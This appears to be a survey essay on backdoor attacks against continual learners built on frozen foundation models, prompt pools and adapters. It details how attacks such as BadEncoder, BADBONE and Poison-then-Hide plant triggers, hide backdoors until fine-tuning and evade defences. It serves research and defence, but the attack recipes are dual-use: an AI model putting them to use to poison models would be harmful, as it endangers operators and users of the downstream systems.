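# Backdoor risks in continual learning with frozen foundation models, adapters and prompt pools

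## How a frozen model learns new tasks, and what a backdoor is

Continual learning means training a single machine-learning model on a sequence of tasks, when the data from earlier tasks is mostly unavailable by the time a later one begins. Many current systems build on a foundation model, a large network already trained on broad data, and keep its weights frozen. For each new task, they train a small added part and store it alongside the foundation model.

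A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when an input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. Continual learners are exposed to backdoors because they collect parts over time from different sources: the foundation model from one organisation, training data from others, and sometimes whole modules from strangers. The main question is whether a backdoor introduced through one of these parts still works after the system learns more tasks.

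### Learning new classes without losing old ones

*LibContinual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separates the settings of continual learning by the information that comes with a test input. In task-incremental learning, each input comes with the identity of its task. In domain-incremental learning, the labels stay the same and only the kind of input changes, for example from photographs to drawings. In class-incremental learning, which is harder than either, each task has classes that no other task contains, and the system must choose among all the classes so far without being told which task an input belongs to. A common benchmark, Split CIFAR-100, divides 100 classes of small images into ten tasks of ten classes each. After the third task, the system must choose among thirty classes, although it never trained on all thirty at once.

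The central difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data. Training on task 2 changes the weights to reduce the error on task 2's examples, and nothing keeps them at the values task 1 depended on. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning*, measured this forgetting in a vision transformer, an image model that cuts a picture into patches and processes them as a sequence. After they trained all its weights on the Split CIFAR-100 tasks one at a time, its average accuracy was 33.6%, compared with 90.9% when the same model trained on all the data together.

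One remedy is replay, which stores some examples of each task and trains on them again later. It works fairly well with enough storage. In the same experiments, a simple replay method reached 82.5% with 50 stored images per class, but only 67.9% with ten. Many organisations cannot keep old data because of privacy or cost, so much recent work avoids replay.

Freezing the large model, or backbone, protects the general features it computes, but is not enough on its own. When Wang and colleagues froze the backbone and trained the rest naively on one task after another, accuracy fell to 17.7%, lower than when they trained the whole model. The classifier on top still changed with every task, which damaged the mapping from features to labels even though the features stayed the same. Their method, L2P (short for "learning to prompt"), adds small trainable modules to the frozen backbone and controls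 which of them each task may change. It reached 83.8% accuracy with no stored examples.

*Few-Shot Continual Learning for 3D Brain MRI with Frozen Foundation Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that freezing a model can prevent forgetting but lower its initial performance. The first task was to outline tumours in medical scans, scored by the overlap between predicted and true outlines (1 is perfect), and the second was to estimate the age of a brain. When the full model was trained on the tasks in sequence, its tumour score fell from 0.80 after the first task to 0.16 after the second. With a separate small module for each task and everything else frozen, the tumour score could not change, because later training altered nothing that the first task used, but it started at only 0.60. The method also needs to know at test time which task it faces, which makes the problem much easier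 than class-incremental learning.

### Prompts, adapters and low-rank updates

In this literature, a prompt is a small set of trainable vectors added to the input or inner layers of a frozen model. The vectors need not correspond to words. For images, a prompt can also be a trainable border of pixels around the picture. L2P places its prompts before the sequence of image patches, and the frozen network processes the longer sequence as usual. On Split CIFAR-100, the system has ten prompts of five vectors each, and each vector has 768 numbers, for a total of 38,400. Ten more vectors, used as labels for finding the prompts, bring the total to 46,080 trainable numbers, about 0.05% of the backbone's size.

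An adapter is a small trainable module added to a frozen model. In the original design, engineers insert extra layers with a narrow middle into each block of the network. Data pass through the old and new layers in turn, which slows the model somewhat. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, measured delays of 20 to 30% on a mid-sized language model that handled one short text at a time, and proposed the low-rank update, which avoids this delay. The word adapter usually covers low-rank updates too.

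A low-rank update leaves a weight matrix $W$ in place and adds a correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is a $d \times r$ matrix and $A$ is an $r \times k$ matrix, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. Training changes only $B$ and $A$. With the sizes that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives as typical, $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so it holds 16,777,216 numbers. An update of rank 8 has $8 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 65{,}536$, which is 1/256 as many.

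Two features of this design matter for security. First, the files are small. Hu and colleagues shrank the file for a fine-tuned GPT-3 (a language model with 175 billion weights) from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, which makes it easy to publish, download and swap. Second, an operator can compute $W + BA$ once and store the result in place of $W$. The correction then adds no computation at run time, and anyone who still has $B$ and $A$ can subtract it to recover $W$. Somebody who receives only the merged matrix cannot tell by inspecting it how much of each entry comes from the correction.

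### How a prompt pool selects prompts

A class-incremental system that stores several modules needs a routing rule to decide which module handles an input. L2P's rule has become the standard reference point. L2P stores its prompts in a prompt pool, which pairs each prompt $P_i$ with a trainable key vector $k_i$.

An image first goes through the frozen backbone with no prompt attached. The backbone's summary vector for the image becomes the query, $q$. The system then compares the query with each key by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction and ignores their lengths:

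$$\cos(q, k_i) = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\|q\|\,\|k_i\|}$$

The method takes the prompts whose keys score highest (five out of ten on Split CIFAR-100) and puts them in front of the image patches. The extended sequence goes through the frozen backbone a second time, and a classifier turns the result into a label.

Suppose a pool has two prompts with keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the system picks the one whose key is most similar to the image's query. If the query is $(0.8, 0.6)$, all three vectors have length 1, so the similarities are the dot products, $0.8 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0 = 0.8$ for the first key and $0.8 \times 0 + 0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$ for the second, and the system picks the first prompt. It would pick the second for a query of $(0.6, 0.8)$. A different subject in the picture, or a deliberate mark on it, can therefore change which prompt is used by turning the query past the diagonal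 between the keys.

During training, the classification error adjusts the chosen prompts and the classifier, while a separate loss term pulls the chosen keys towards the query so that similar images are matched to the same prompts next time. Since the backbone never changes, an image produces the same query after the tenth task as after the first, but the keys can move. As a result, an old module can be intact while inputs that belong to it no longer reach it. *Learning Representations for Parameter-Free Retrieval in Continual Fine-Tuning of Pre-Trained Models* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) calls this retriever forgetting.

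Tasks share more prompts when they are more alike. Wang and colleagues found that the tasks in Split CIFAR-100 used largely the same prompts, while those in a sequence of five dissimilar datasets, including handwritten digits, clothing and house numbers, shared them much less. The dissimilar tasks needed some separate prompts, since replacing the pool with a single prompt cut final accuracy on the five datasets from 81.1% to 52.0%.

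### What happens to old modules

In L2P, all tasks share one pool of prompts, and training on a later task changes any old prompt it selects. Other systems handle old modules differently, and this determines which inputs an old module can affect and whether later training can alter it.

One approach is to give each task its own module and freeze it when the task ends. *DualPrompt* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) does this in part. It gives each task an "expert" prompt with a key, and all tasks share one "general" prompt. During training, the system selects the expert prompt by the known task identity. At test time, it selects the one whose key is closest to the input. The expert prompt from task 1 therefore does not change after that task, but every later task updates the general prompt.

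Smith, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *CODA-Prompt*, replace selection with a weighted mix. Each stored component contributes to the final prompt in proportion to the similarity between its key and the query:

$$p = \alpha_1 P_1 + \alpha_2 P_2 + \dots + \alpha_M P_M$$

With the toy example's keys and query, the prompt would be $0.8\,P_1 + 0.6\,P_2$. The full method first multiplies the query by a trainable vector for each component, so that a component's weight can depend on some features and not others. At each new task, the system freezes the old components and adds new ones. Every component contributes to the prompt unless its similarity is zero, so prompts for later tasks contain material from earlier ones by design.

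In language models the usual approach is to add updates together. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, train a fresh low-rank update for each task, keep the old ones fixed and apply the sum to every input:

$$W' = W + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + \dots + B_tA_t$$

O-LoRA adds a training penalty that pushes each new update to act in directions perpendicular to those of earlier updates, to limit interference. On a benchmark of text-classification tasks, a single low-rank update trained on all tasks in turn ended at 43.7% average accuracy. Separate updates added together without the penalty reached 66.4%, and O-LoRA reached 75.8%. With fifteen tasks, the single update scored 1.6% and O-LoRA scored 69.6%. O-LoRA does no routing, so every update contributes to every answer at full strength.

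Recent work has revived the idea of a single shared module, despite the collapse of the single update. In *Anchor Behavior, Not Parameters*, Bui, Dang and colleagues (2026) train one prompt for all tasks. They let its parameters change freely but penalise any change in what the prompt contributes for old classes. To do this, they store the mean and spread of each class's queries and draw artificial queries from them during later training. If the data used to compute those statistics included poisoned examples, the penalty may also protect the response to them.

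Much of the 2025 and 2026 literature varies these designs. *Rehearsal-free and Task-free Online Continual Learning With Contrastive Prompt* (2025) still retrieves the prompt with the closest key, then assigns the image to the class with the nearest average feature vector. L2P and DualPrompt give each input one query and each prompt one key, and *Multiple Queries with Multiple Keys* (2025) increases both. The method Hash, from *Is Parameter Isolation Better for Prompt-Based Continual Learning?*, returns to a shared pool whose old prompts remain trainable, and mixes the two best prompts for each image. In that paper's comparison on Split CIFAR-100 with one of the backbones, Hash reaches 95.1% accuracy, against 79 to 81% for L2P, DualPrompt and CODA-Prompt, which remain the usual baselines.

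Le and colleagues go back to one adapter per task. They store a statistical description of the features each adapter produces on its own task, and use a majority vote over a batch to pick the adapter whose description best fits the inputs. Each new adapter also reuses some of the directions that earlier adapters learned. *Shared LoRA Subspaces for almost Strict Continual Learning* (2026) takes reuse further, with a single low-rank space that the system updates at every task and that can incorporate public adapters. In *Task-Anchored Representation Shaping for Pre-Trained Model-Based Continual Learning*, Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the accuracy loss in current methods to routing. Accuracy stayed nearly level as tasks accumulated when they supplied the true task identity, but otherwise fell along with the system's ability to guess the task.

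| How the system keeps old modules | Can later training change an old module? | Which inputs does an old module affect? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common pool with selection | Yes, whenever a later task selects it | Those whose queries match its key | L2P |
| One frozen module per task | No | Those that routing sends to it | DualPrompt's expert prompts |
| One shared module | Yes, at every task | All | DualPrompt's general prompt |
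| Weighted mix of frozen components | No | Nearly all, by varying amounts | CODA-Prompt |
| Sum of frozen updates | No | All, at full strength | O-LoRA |

### What counts as a backdoor

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys attacks on image models. In the classic demonstration, BadNets, researchers stamped a small visible patch on a few training images and changed their labels to one the attacker had chosen. The trained model gave that label to almost any image with the patch, and its accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. Later triggers include faint blended patterns, slight warps of the whole picture and everyday objects such as glasses. In clean-label poisoning, the altered training images keep their correct labels, so checking for mislabelled examples does not reveal them.

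Researchers describe a backdoor by its attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's chosen output, and by the model's clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on inputs without a trigger. Neither means much alone, since a broken model that gives the attacker's label to everything has an attack success rate of 100%. Even a model without a backdoor can have a rate above zero. If the test images come evenly from 100 classes, including the target class, about 1% of them belong to that class and should get its label anyway. In continual learning, clean accuracy on early tasks also declines through ordinary forgetting, so the fair comparison is with the same learner after the same tasks without the poison.

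From the outside, a backdoor can look like an adversarial perturbation, which is a small change to an input that makes an untampered model give a wrong answer. The attacker computes the perturbation against the finished model and plants nothing in it. Some attacks need both a poisoned model and a crafted perturbation, and Abbasi and colleagues count certain attacks as backdoors even though they require no access to training. The stricter definition used here requires the hidden behaviour to enter through training or the weights. A simple control is to apply the same trigger to a clean copy of the model. If the trigger works equally well there, the poison contributed nothing. This control is especially important with a frozen backbone, because a pattern optimised against a public model may fool that model without any poisoned data.

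Some poisoning merely makes a model worse. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, classes this as an attack on availability. It classes backdoor poisoning as an attack on integrity, along with the adversarial perturbations just described. Routine tests will usually reveal a large loss of accuracy but not a backdoor, because they contain no trigger. According to *Attack On Prompt* (2024), which plants a backdoor in learners with prompt pools, earlier attacks on continual learners mostly aimed at general damage.

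### Where an attacker can get in

Every task depends on the backbone, so a backdoor there can affect more tasks than one in any other part. An attacker may publish a tampered model or alter a released one. Abbasi and colleagues report that backdoors in pre-trained image encoders carry over to classifiers that other people build on them. The operator can examine the weights but seldom has the original training data.

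An attacker who can influence one task's data has much less control. They can alter or contribute some of the examples, and the operator's own training then implants the backdoor. A system without replay no longer has those examples once the next task begins, so an operator who becomes suspicious three tasks later can inspect only the trained module and its key.

An attacker who supplies a module for download chooses its weights directly, and the operator may never see any training data for it. Using downloaded modules is ordinary practice, and *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes the growing number of ready-made low-rank updates on public sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face. Systems that incorporate public adapters into a shared space bring a stranger's weights into the part that later tasks will train on.

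Contributed updates come from several parties training one model together. In federated learning, each participant trains on private data and sends only weight changes, which the operator's server combines without seeing the data. A single malicious participant can send changes designed to keep their effect after they are combined with the others. Abbasi and colleagues also describe attacks that divide a trigger among several participants so that no one contribution looks unusual.

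### Persistence, spread and inheritance

A backdoor can reach later tasks in three senses, and each needs a different measurement. Suppose the poison enters with task $p$, and let $s_{j,t}$ be the attack success rate on triggered inputs from task $j$'s classes, measured after the system has learned task $t$.

A backdoor is persistent if it still works after the system has learned later tasks, meaning that $s_{p,t}$ stays high as $t$ grows beyond $p$. Some designs nearly guarantee this. In the brain-scan system of Chen and colleagues, nothing later can alter the first task's module, including any backdoor planted in it. Class-incremental systems do not guarantee persistence even when they freeze old modules, because triggered inputs may match new keys instead of the old ones, and new classes compete for the final label.

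Spread means that the trigger also works on inputs from classes learned in other tasks, so $s_{j,t}$ is high for some $j$ other than $p$. An obvious way for a backdoor to spread is through a module that handles every input, such as DualPrompt's general prompt or any term in O-LoRA's sum. If each task has its own frozen module, the trigger would have to change the query enough to route an image from another task to the poisoned module, or act through some part that the tasks share.

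Inheritance means that a module trained later on clean data acquires a backdoor from a part it builds on. That part may be the backbone or an earlier adapter whose directions the new module reuses. To test for inheritance, an experimenter trains the same module on the same clean data twice, once over the tampered part and once over a clean copy, and compares the attack success rates. This test requires only one round of adaptation, and many experiments stop there. Their results bear on inheritance but don't show whether the backdoor persists, because a backdoor that survives one round of clean training may still fade over ten.

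## Backdoors planted in the shared backbone

A poisoned backbone can affect modules that the operator trains entirely on clean data, because every module works with the features the backbone computes. If the backbone gives any image containing a trigger the features of a truck, a classifier trained only on clean data to recognise trucks will label that image a truck.

### Matching the features of a reference image

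*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) demonstrated this on image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a feature vector. The attacker supplies the encoder and never sees the data that victims later use to train classifiers. The attacker does need unlabelled images and at least one picture of the target class (the reference image), which can come from the web.

Starting from the clean encoder $f$, the attacker adjusts the weights to obtain a tampered encoder $f'$. Let $x$ be an ordinary image, $x \oplus e$ the same image with the trigger, and $r$ the reference image. Training pushes up three cosine similarities:

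$$s\big(f'(x \oplus e),\, f'(r)\big), \qquad s\big(f'(r),\, f(r)\big), \qquad s\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big)$$

Matching the features of triggered images to those of the reference image creates the backdoor. When Jia and colleagues left out this step, attack success fell to 9.48%, about chance level for ten classes. Keeping the reference image's features close to their old values helps later classifiers recognise it as a truck, and attack success was 59.15% without this constraint. Applying the same constraint to ordinary images keeps the encoder useful. Without it, clean accuracy dropped to about 50%, and the attack also failed because the classifier no longer recognised the reference image.

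In the main experiment, they trained an encoder on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and planted the backdoor. They then trained a new classifier over the encoder with clean images from STL-10, which also has ten classes. The classifier labelled 99.73% of test images "truck" when a white square was added in the corner. With a classifier trained over the clean encoder, the figure was 10.38%, roughly the share of trucks in the test set. The clean encoder is the right control, so this comparison directly measures whether the new classifier inherits the backdoor. Accuracy on ordinary images was almost the same, at 76.18% with the tampered encoder and 76.14% with the clean one. The attack also succeeded on more than 99.8% of STL-10 test images with each of two encoders in public use, one from Google and the image half of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text.

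The attack's success depended heavily on the reference image. Jia and colleagues collected three pictures of trucks from the internet. One gave the 99.73% result, while the other two gave 11.64% and 0.23% because the classifier did not label those pictures as trucks. Using all three together raised the success rate to 99.24%. The attacker controls which features a triggered image gets, but the victim's classifier determines which class those features are assigned to. That assignment is fixed in ordinary transfer learning once the classifier has finished training, but it can change with every task in a class-incremental system.

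### How a new class can take over the trigger

Suppose a tampered backbone gives every triggered image the feature vector $(1, 0)$. The classifier stores one row of weights for each class, scores each class by the dot product of its row with the image's features, and picks the class with the highest score. After the first task, the row for cat is $(0.9, 0.1)$ and the row for dog is $(0.2, 0.8)$. A triggered image scores 0.9 for cat and 0.2 for dog, so the classifier labels it a cat, as the attacker intended.

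A later task adds trucks, with the row $(1.1, -0.2)$. The triggered image scores 1.1 for truck, and from then on the system calls it a truck. The backbone has not changed, and neither have the rows for cat and dog. An ordinary cat with features $(0.8, 0.6)$ still gets the right label, though only just:

| Image | Features | Cat score | Dog score | Truck score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any image with the trigger | (1, 0) | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
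| An ordinary cat | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

Learning about trucks has cut the attack success rate for "cat" from 100% to zero, but it has not erased the backdoor. Every triggered image still gets the same label regardless of its content, and the attacker has only lost control over which label that is. This defeats an attacker who wanted an intruder to be labelled a cat, but it may not matter to one who only wanted the system to miss the intruder. An experiment on a growing set of classes should therefore record all the labels that triggered images receive, because the success rate for the original target alone can make a surviving backdoor look erased.

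It is hard to guess how often this would happen with BadEncoder. Its triggered images share features with a real picture of the target class, so a classifier that assigned them to a new class would probably misclassify that picture and others like it too. Training with replay would discourage this error, because the stored examples would expose it. Without replay, the new task's data would not penalise a truck row that also scores highly on cats.

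There is some evidence that a new classifier can break the link between a trigger and its label. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*, planted backdoors in CLIP that made it match triggered images with captions for "banana". They then froze the model and trained a linear classifier on clean images. For four fairly simple attacks, the success rate fell from 60–99% to below 6%, plausibly because these attacks tied the trigger to the caption, which the new classifier doesn't use. For BadCLIP, which optimises its trigger against both image and text features, the rate only fell from 99.83% to 99.70%. (A different attack, on prompt learning, is also called BadCLIP.) Whether a module trained on clean data inherits a backdoor may therefore depend on how the attacker built the backdoor.

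Ordinary prompts trained on clean images did not stop BadCLIP either. Zhang and colleagues had to add a penalty that pushed the prompted model's features away from the original model's, which cut the attack's success rate to 2.76%.

In a prompt pool, the backbone also computes the query that selects the prompts. If a tampered backbone gives all triggered images nearly the same features, their queries will also be nearly the same, and the system should select the same prompts for them whichever task they come from. The attacker would then influence which prompts are selected as well as the final label. However, the image goes through the backbone a second time with the selected prompts attached, and BadEncoder's training did not account for prompts, so the features may no longer match those of the reference image. None of these experiments used a prompt pool, so both effects are conjectures.

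### Anticipating the victim's prompt

*BADBONE* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on victims who learn a border of pixels as the prompt for a frozen backbone. The backbone is a complete classifier with 1,000 outputs, one for each class of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A victim with ten classes assigns each to one of these outputs, ignores the rest, and trains the border until the assigned outputs give the right answers. A border 30 pixels wide on an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 69,840 numbers to train.

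The victim can learn any prompt, and the attacker never sees it, so the attacker imitates the victim's prompt learning. They first freeze the backbone and learn a prompt on data that resemble the victim's. Then they hold this prompt fixed and fine-tune the backbone so that prompted images with a trigger get the target label. Changing the backbone also changes which prompt works best, so the attacker repeats both steps.

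Yang and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem on two levels. If $\theta$ stands for the backbone's weights and $\phi$ for the prompt, the attacker looks for

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\ \ell_{\text{prompt}}(\theta^*, \phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \ell_{\text{poisoning}}(\theta, \phi)$$

The loss $\ell_{\text{prompt}}$ is the ordinary classification error on clean images, so $\phi^*$ is the prompt an honest user would learn over the poisoned backbone. The weights $\theta^*$ are those that best serve the attacker when such a prompt is present. Solving this exactly is impractical, so the attacker alternates between the two phases.

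The poisoning loss balances three aims:

$$\ell_{\text{poisoning}} = \gamma\,\ell_{\text{trigger}} + \beta\,\ell_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{pretrain}}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{trigger}}$ is the error in giving triggered images the target label, $\ell_{\text{clean}}$ is the error on ordinary images from the victim's kind of task, and $\ell_{\text{pretrain}}$ is the error on ImageNet. The weights $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $\alpha$ set the relative importance of these three errors. With $\ell_{\text{trigger}}$ alone, ResNet18, a small backbone, reached 100% attack success but only 10.48% accuracy on the victim's task and 3.13% on ImageNet.

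The experiments covered three backbones (ResNet18, the larger ResNet50, and BiT-M, which has a similar structure but had more pre-training data) and three tasks. These were CIFAR-10, house numbers from street photographs (SVHN), and types of land use in satellite images (EuroSAT). Yang and colleagues gave half of each training set to the attacker and half to the victim. With ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, a white square in the corner achieved 98.66% attack success after the victim had learned a prompt on clean data. Over a clean backbone, the figure was 12.44%. The other tasks gave similar results:

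| Victim's task, with ResNet50 | Attack success, tampered backbone | Attack success, clean backbone | Clean accuracy, tampered backbone | Clean accuracy, clean backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.66% | 12.44% | 91.04% | 51.58% |
| SVHN | 99.19% | 22.96% | 93.16% | 57.91% |
| EuroSAT | 96.92% | 10.68% | 95.48% | 75.68% |

The tampered backbone is far better at the victim's task than the clean one because the attacker has fine-tuned it on that task. This makes it attractive to anyone choosing between backbones, but it could also reveal the attack to an operator with a trusted copy of the original. On ImageNet, the ResNet50 poisoned for CIFAR-10 scored 72.03%, compared with 76.15% for the original. A supposedly general model that has lost four points on its own benchmark and gained 39 on a particular downstream task has very likely been trained on that task.

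Yang and colleagues also built an untargeted version, in which any wrong label counts as a success. With ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, the backdoored backbone misclassified 94.88% of triggered images, but the clean backbone with a prompt already misclassified 49.20% of them, so the backdoor accounts for only part of the error rate.

### Does the backdoor really need both the prompt and the trigger?

According to Yang and colleagues, the backdoor activates only when a learned prompt and the trigger are both present. If so, an inspector who tests the downloaded backbone alone could apply the exact trigger and still not detect the backdoor. The prompted model classifies ordinary images well, which shows that the trigger is necessary, but the evidence that the prompt is necessary is weaker.

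To test this, they added the trigger to ImageNet photographs and ran them through the tampered backbone without a prompt. Only 0.10% of the images received the target label, the same share as with a clean backbone. But this experiment removed the prompt and replaced the CIFAR-10 images with ImageNet ones at the same time. The backdoor may have failed to activate because the prompt was missing, or because it only responds to images like those the attacker poisoned. Testing triggered CIFAR-10 images without a prompt would distinguish between these explanations.

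The reported error rates are also odd. The tampered and clean ResNet50 backbones both misclassified 24.16% of the triggered ImageNet pictures, yet in the main results the tampered ResNet50 misclassified about 28% of ImageNet pictures without the trigger. It is hard to see how adding the trigger could improve its accuracy to exactly the clean model's level, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

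The attack works even when the victim learns a different form of prompt from the attacker's. Yang and colleagues poisoned a ResNet18 using border prompts, then had the victim learn a patch of pixels at a fixed place in the image. The attack succeeded 97.28% of the time. It also worked with patches at random positions. All of these prompts change pixels before the image enters the backbone. BadBone's experiments don't include vision transformers or the inserted vectors that L2P and its successors use.

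The experiments show more clearly how closely the attacker's data must resemble the victim's. When the attacker used STL-10 and the victim used CIFAR-10, the attack success rate with ResNet18 was 97.64%, against 17.02% for a clean backbone. The victim's accuracy was 54.16%, almost the same as the 54.10% from a clean backbone, so the suspicious gain in accuracy disappears in this case. The two datasets contain similar objects, and Yang and colleagues reordered the classes of one to match the other. When the attacker had only photographs of faces labelled by gender, the success rate was 79.26%, but the victim's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 11.50%, barely better than guessing among ten classes and too low for any operator to deploy the model.

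### BadBone against six defences

Yang and colleagues tested three methods for detecting backdoors and three for removing them. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign images to that class. It flags a model if one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others. The threshold is a score of 2, and the six tampered models scored between 1.03 and 1.45, so Neural Cleanse missed all of them. ABS, which looks for individual neurons that can push the model's predictions towards one class, also classified all six as clean.

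MNTD, which trains detectors on many examples of clean and backdoored models, had mixed results. Of 50 such detectors, only 2% flagged the targeted ResNet18 and ResNet50 models, but 98% flagged the targeted BiT-M model and all flagged its untargeted counterpart. The BiT-M results may not show that MNTD detected the backdoor, because Yang and colleagues do not report how many detectors flag a clean BiT-M. Detectors trained on other models might flag any BiT-M simply because it differs from those models.

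They suggest that most of the defences fail because the backdoor is dormant without a prompt. That cannot explain why the three detectors failed, because they examined the backbone with the learned prompt attached, and the trigger alone is then enough to activate the backdoor. These detectors can also fail without dormancy. Jia and colleagues had similar trouble with classifiers built over BadEncoder, which involves no prompt. Neural Cleanse gave those classifiers scores below 2, and MNTD did no better than chance at telling them from clean ones.

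The three removal methods operated on the backbone itself. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on clean data, then trains the original to reproduce the copy's internal attention patterns. On ResNet50, attack success rose slightly to 99.10% after NAD, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.04% to 81.72%. D-BR failed to remove the backdoor from a ResNet18 model and reduced the model's accuracy to 13.94%.

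CLP, which prunes channels that react too strongly to small changes in the input, removed the backdoor from ResNet18, but Yang and colleagues count it as a failure because accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 77.52% to 52.10%. This seems too harsh, since a clean ResNet18 with a learned prompt reaches only 54.10% on the same task. Most of the lost accuracy had been added by the attacker, and the pruned model is only about two points less accurate than the clean one. This was one model on one task, and the effect on ImageNet accuracy would also matter to anyone who wants to reuse the backbone, but CLP deserves further tests in this setting.

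### A backdoor that returns after fine-tuning

The backdoor in *BADBONE* already works when the victim downloads the model, if a suitable prompt is present. In *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026), the attacker trains a backdoor into an encoder, suppresses it before release, and relies on the victim's fine-tuning to bring it back. The attacker first simulates the victim by fine-tuning several copies of the model, and searches for a faint trigger pattern that works on all of them. Next, the attacker trains the encoder on the backdoor and the ordinary task together. Finally, the attacker trains it until the trigger no longer produces the target label, while keeping the weights close to the original.

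In one experiment, the victim fine-tuned a ResNet50 on satellite scenes in 45 classes, and the attacker wanted the model to classify scenes containing the trigger as "parking lot". The attack's success rate was 0.01% when the model was released and 87.05% after the victim fine-tuned it on clean data. The best of four earlier attacks reached 22.40%. With CLIP, the success rate rose from 6.11% to 60.41%, but it varied widely between runs.

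The attack success rate of 0.01% at release is only partly due to suppression of the backdoor. Before fine-tuning, the hidden ResNet50 recognised only 2.09% of ordinary satellite scenes, about what guessing gives with 45 classes, and a model that cannot yet do the task would produce few successful attacks in any case. Suppression does have an effect, since 0.01% is well below chance, but the rise to 87.05% reflects both the return of the backdoor and the victim's training of the model to classify scenes.

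Jin and colleagues derive conditions under which a victim's training stays close enough to the attacker's simulations for the trigger to work, but they do not claim to know why the victim's updates revive the suppressed backdoor. Their experiments point to two factors. Encoders that had learned the ordinary task better during poisoning tended to show higher attack success after fine-tuning. Optimising the trigger also mattered, because fine-tuning largely erased backdoors that used random noise or regular waves as triggers. The first factor resembles the clean loss in BadBone, since in both attacks the backbone learns the victim's kind of task along with the backdoor.

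Nearly all of these experiments fine-tune the whole model, so their results do not carry over directly to a frozen backbone, where later training cannot change the suppressed weights. The only exception is one run on ResNet18 that used a low-rank update and trained 2.54% of the parameters. Attack success was 54.98%, close to the average of 54.10% with full fine-tuning on the same task. One run is not enough to compare the two kinds of training, but it shows that the backdoor can return without full fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues leave prompt tuning to future work. A prompt changes the features that a frozen model computes, so it might revive a suppressed backdoor, but the victim's training can change those features far less through a prompt than through the weights.

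As with BadBone, the attacker has to anticipate the victim's task. The attack on ResNet50 still had a 94.11% success rate when the attacker and victim trained on different collections of satellite scenes. But it failed when the task changed from photographed house numbers to handwritten digits, even though the ten labels stayed the same. For this test, Jin and colleagues used a stricter measure of success, which counts only images from other classes that the trigger moves to the target label. The rate was 45.22% when the victim fine-tuned on house numbers and 0.04% when the victim used handwritten digits, although the model learned the digits almost perfectly.

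The attack also fails if the victim trains on clean, correctly labeled copies of the pictures that the attacker poisoned. In that experiment, the attack's success rate was 99.65% with no overlap. It fell to 7.22% when the victim's data included clean copies of three-quarters of the poisoned pictures, and to zero when it included clean copies of all of them.

Jin and colleagues tested seven defences, and several appeared to work until the model trained again. Pruning inactive channels from the fine-tuned ResNet50 cut attack success from 87.05% to 20.13%, but accuracy fell from about 93% to 61.69%. More fine-tuning on clean data restored the accuracy but raised attack success to 47.63%. MIMIC, which retrains the encoder to imitate a clean reference model, reduced attack success to below 4%, but fine-tuning raised it again to as much as 47.49%. Because a continual learner keeps training, testing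 it only immediately after a repair is not enough if later training changes the repaired weights.

The one clear success came from *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a detector designed for CLIP. For each class, it searches for a faint pattern that pushes unrelated images into that class, and it raises an alarm if one class is much easier to reach than the rest. Jin and colleagues adapted the method to their setting, and their version flagged all five tampered CLIP models. Fine-tuning on images with the reconstructed pattern and correct labels cut attack success to 2.15%, with accuracy still at 95.07%.

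### From one adaptation to a sequence of tasks

BadEncoder comes closest to testing backdoors across several tasks. Jia and colleagues planted three backdoors in one encoder, each with its own trigger and downstream dataset, and reached success rates of 93.35%, 100% and 100%. They trained a separate classifier for each dataset, which resembles task-incremental learning with frozen modules. The success rates can't be used to predict the result in a class-incremental system, where one classifier has to choose among all the classes.

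BadBone raises a different difficulty because the attacker must know something about the task in advance, and a continual learner's later tasks may not exist when the attacker publishes the backbone. An attacker who prepares the backbone for the first task might succeed there but have no effect on the fifth, or might damage performance on the fifth so badly that the operator discards the backbone, as the experiment with faces suggests. BadBone also relies on the victim assigning classes to the backbone's existing outputs in a known way, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may work less well with a different assignment. This assumption would often fail in a class-incremental system, which usually trains new outputs for each task.

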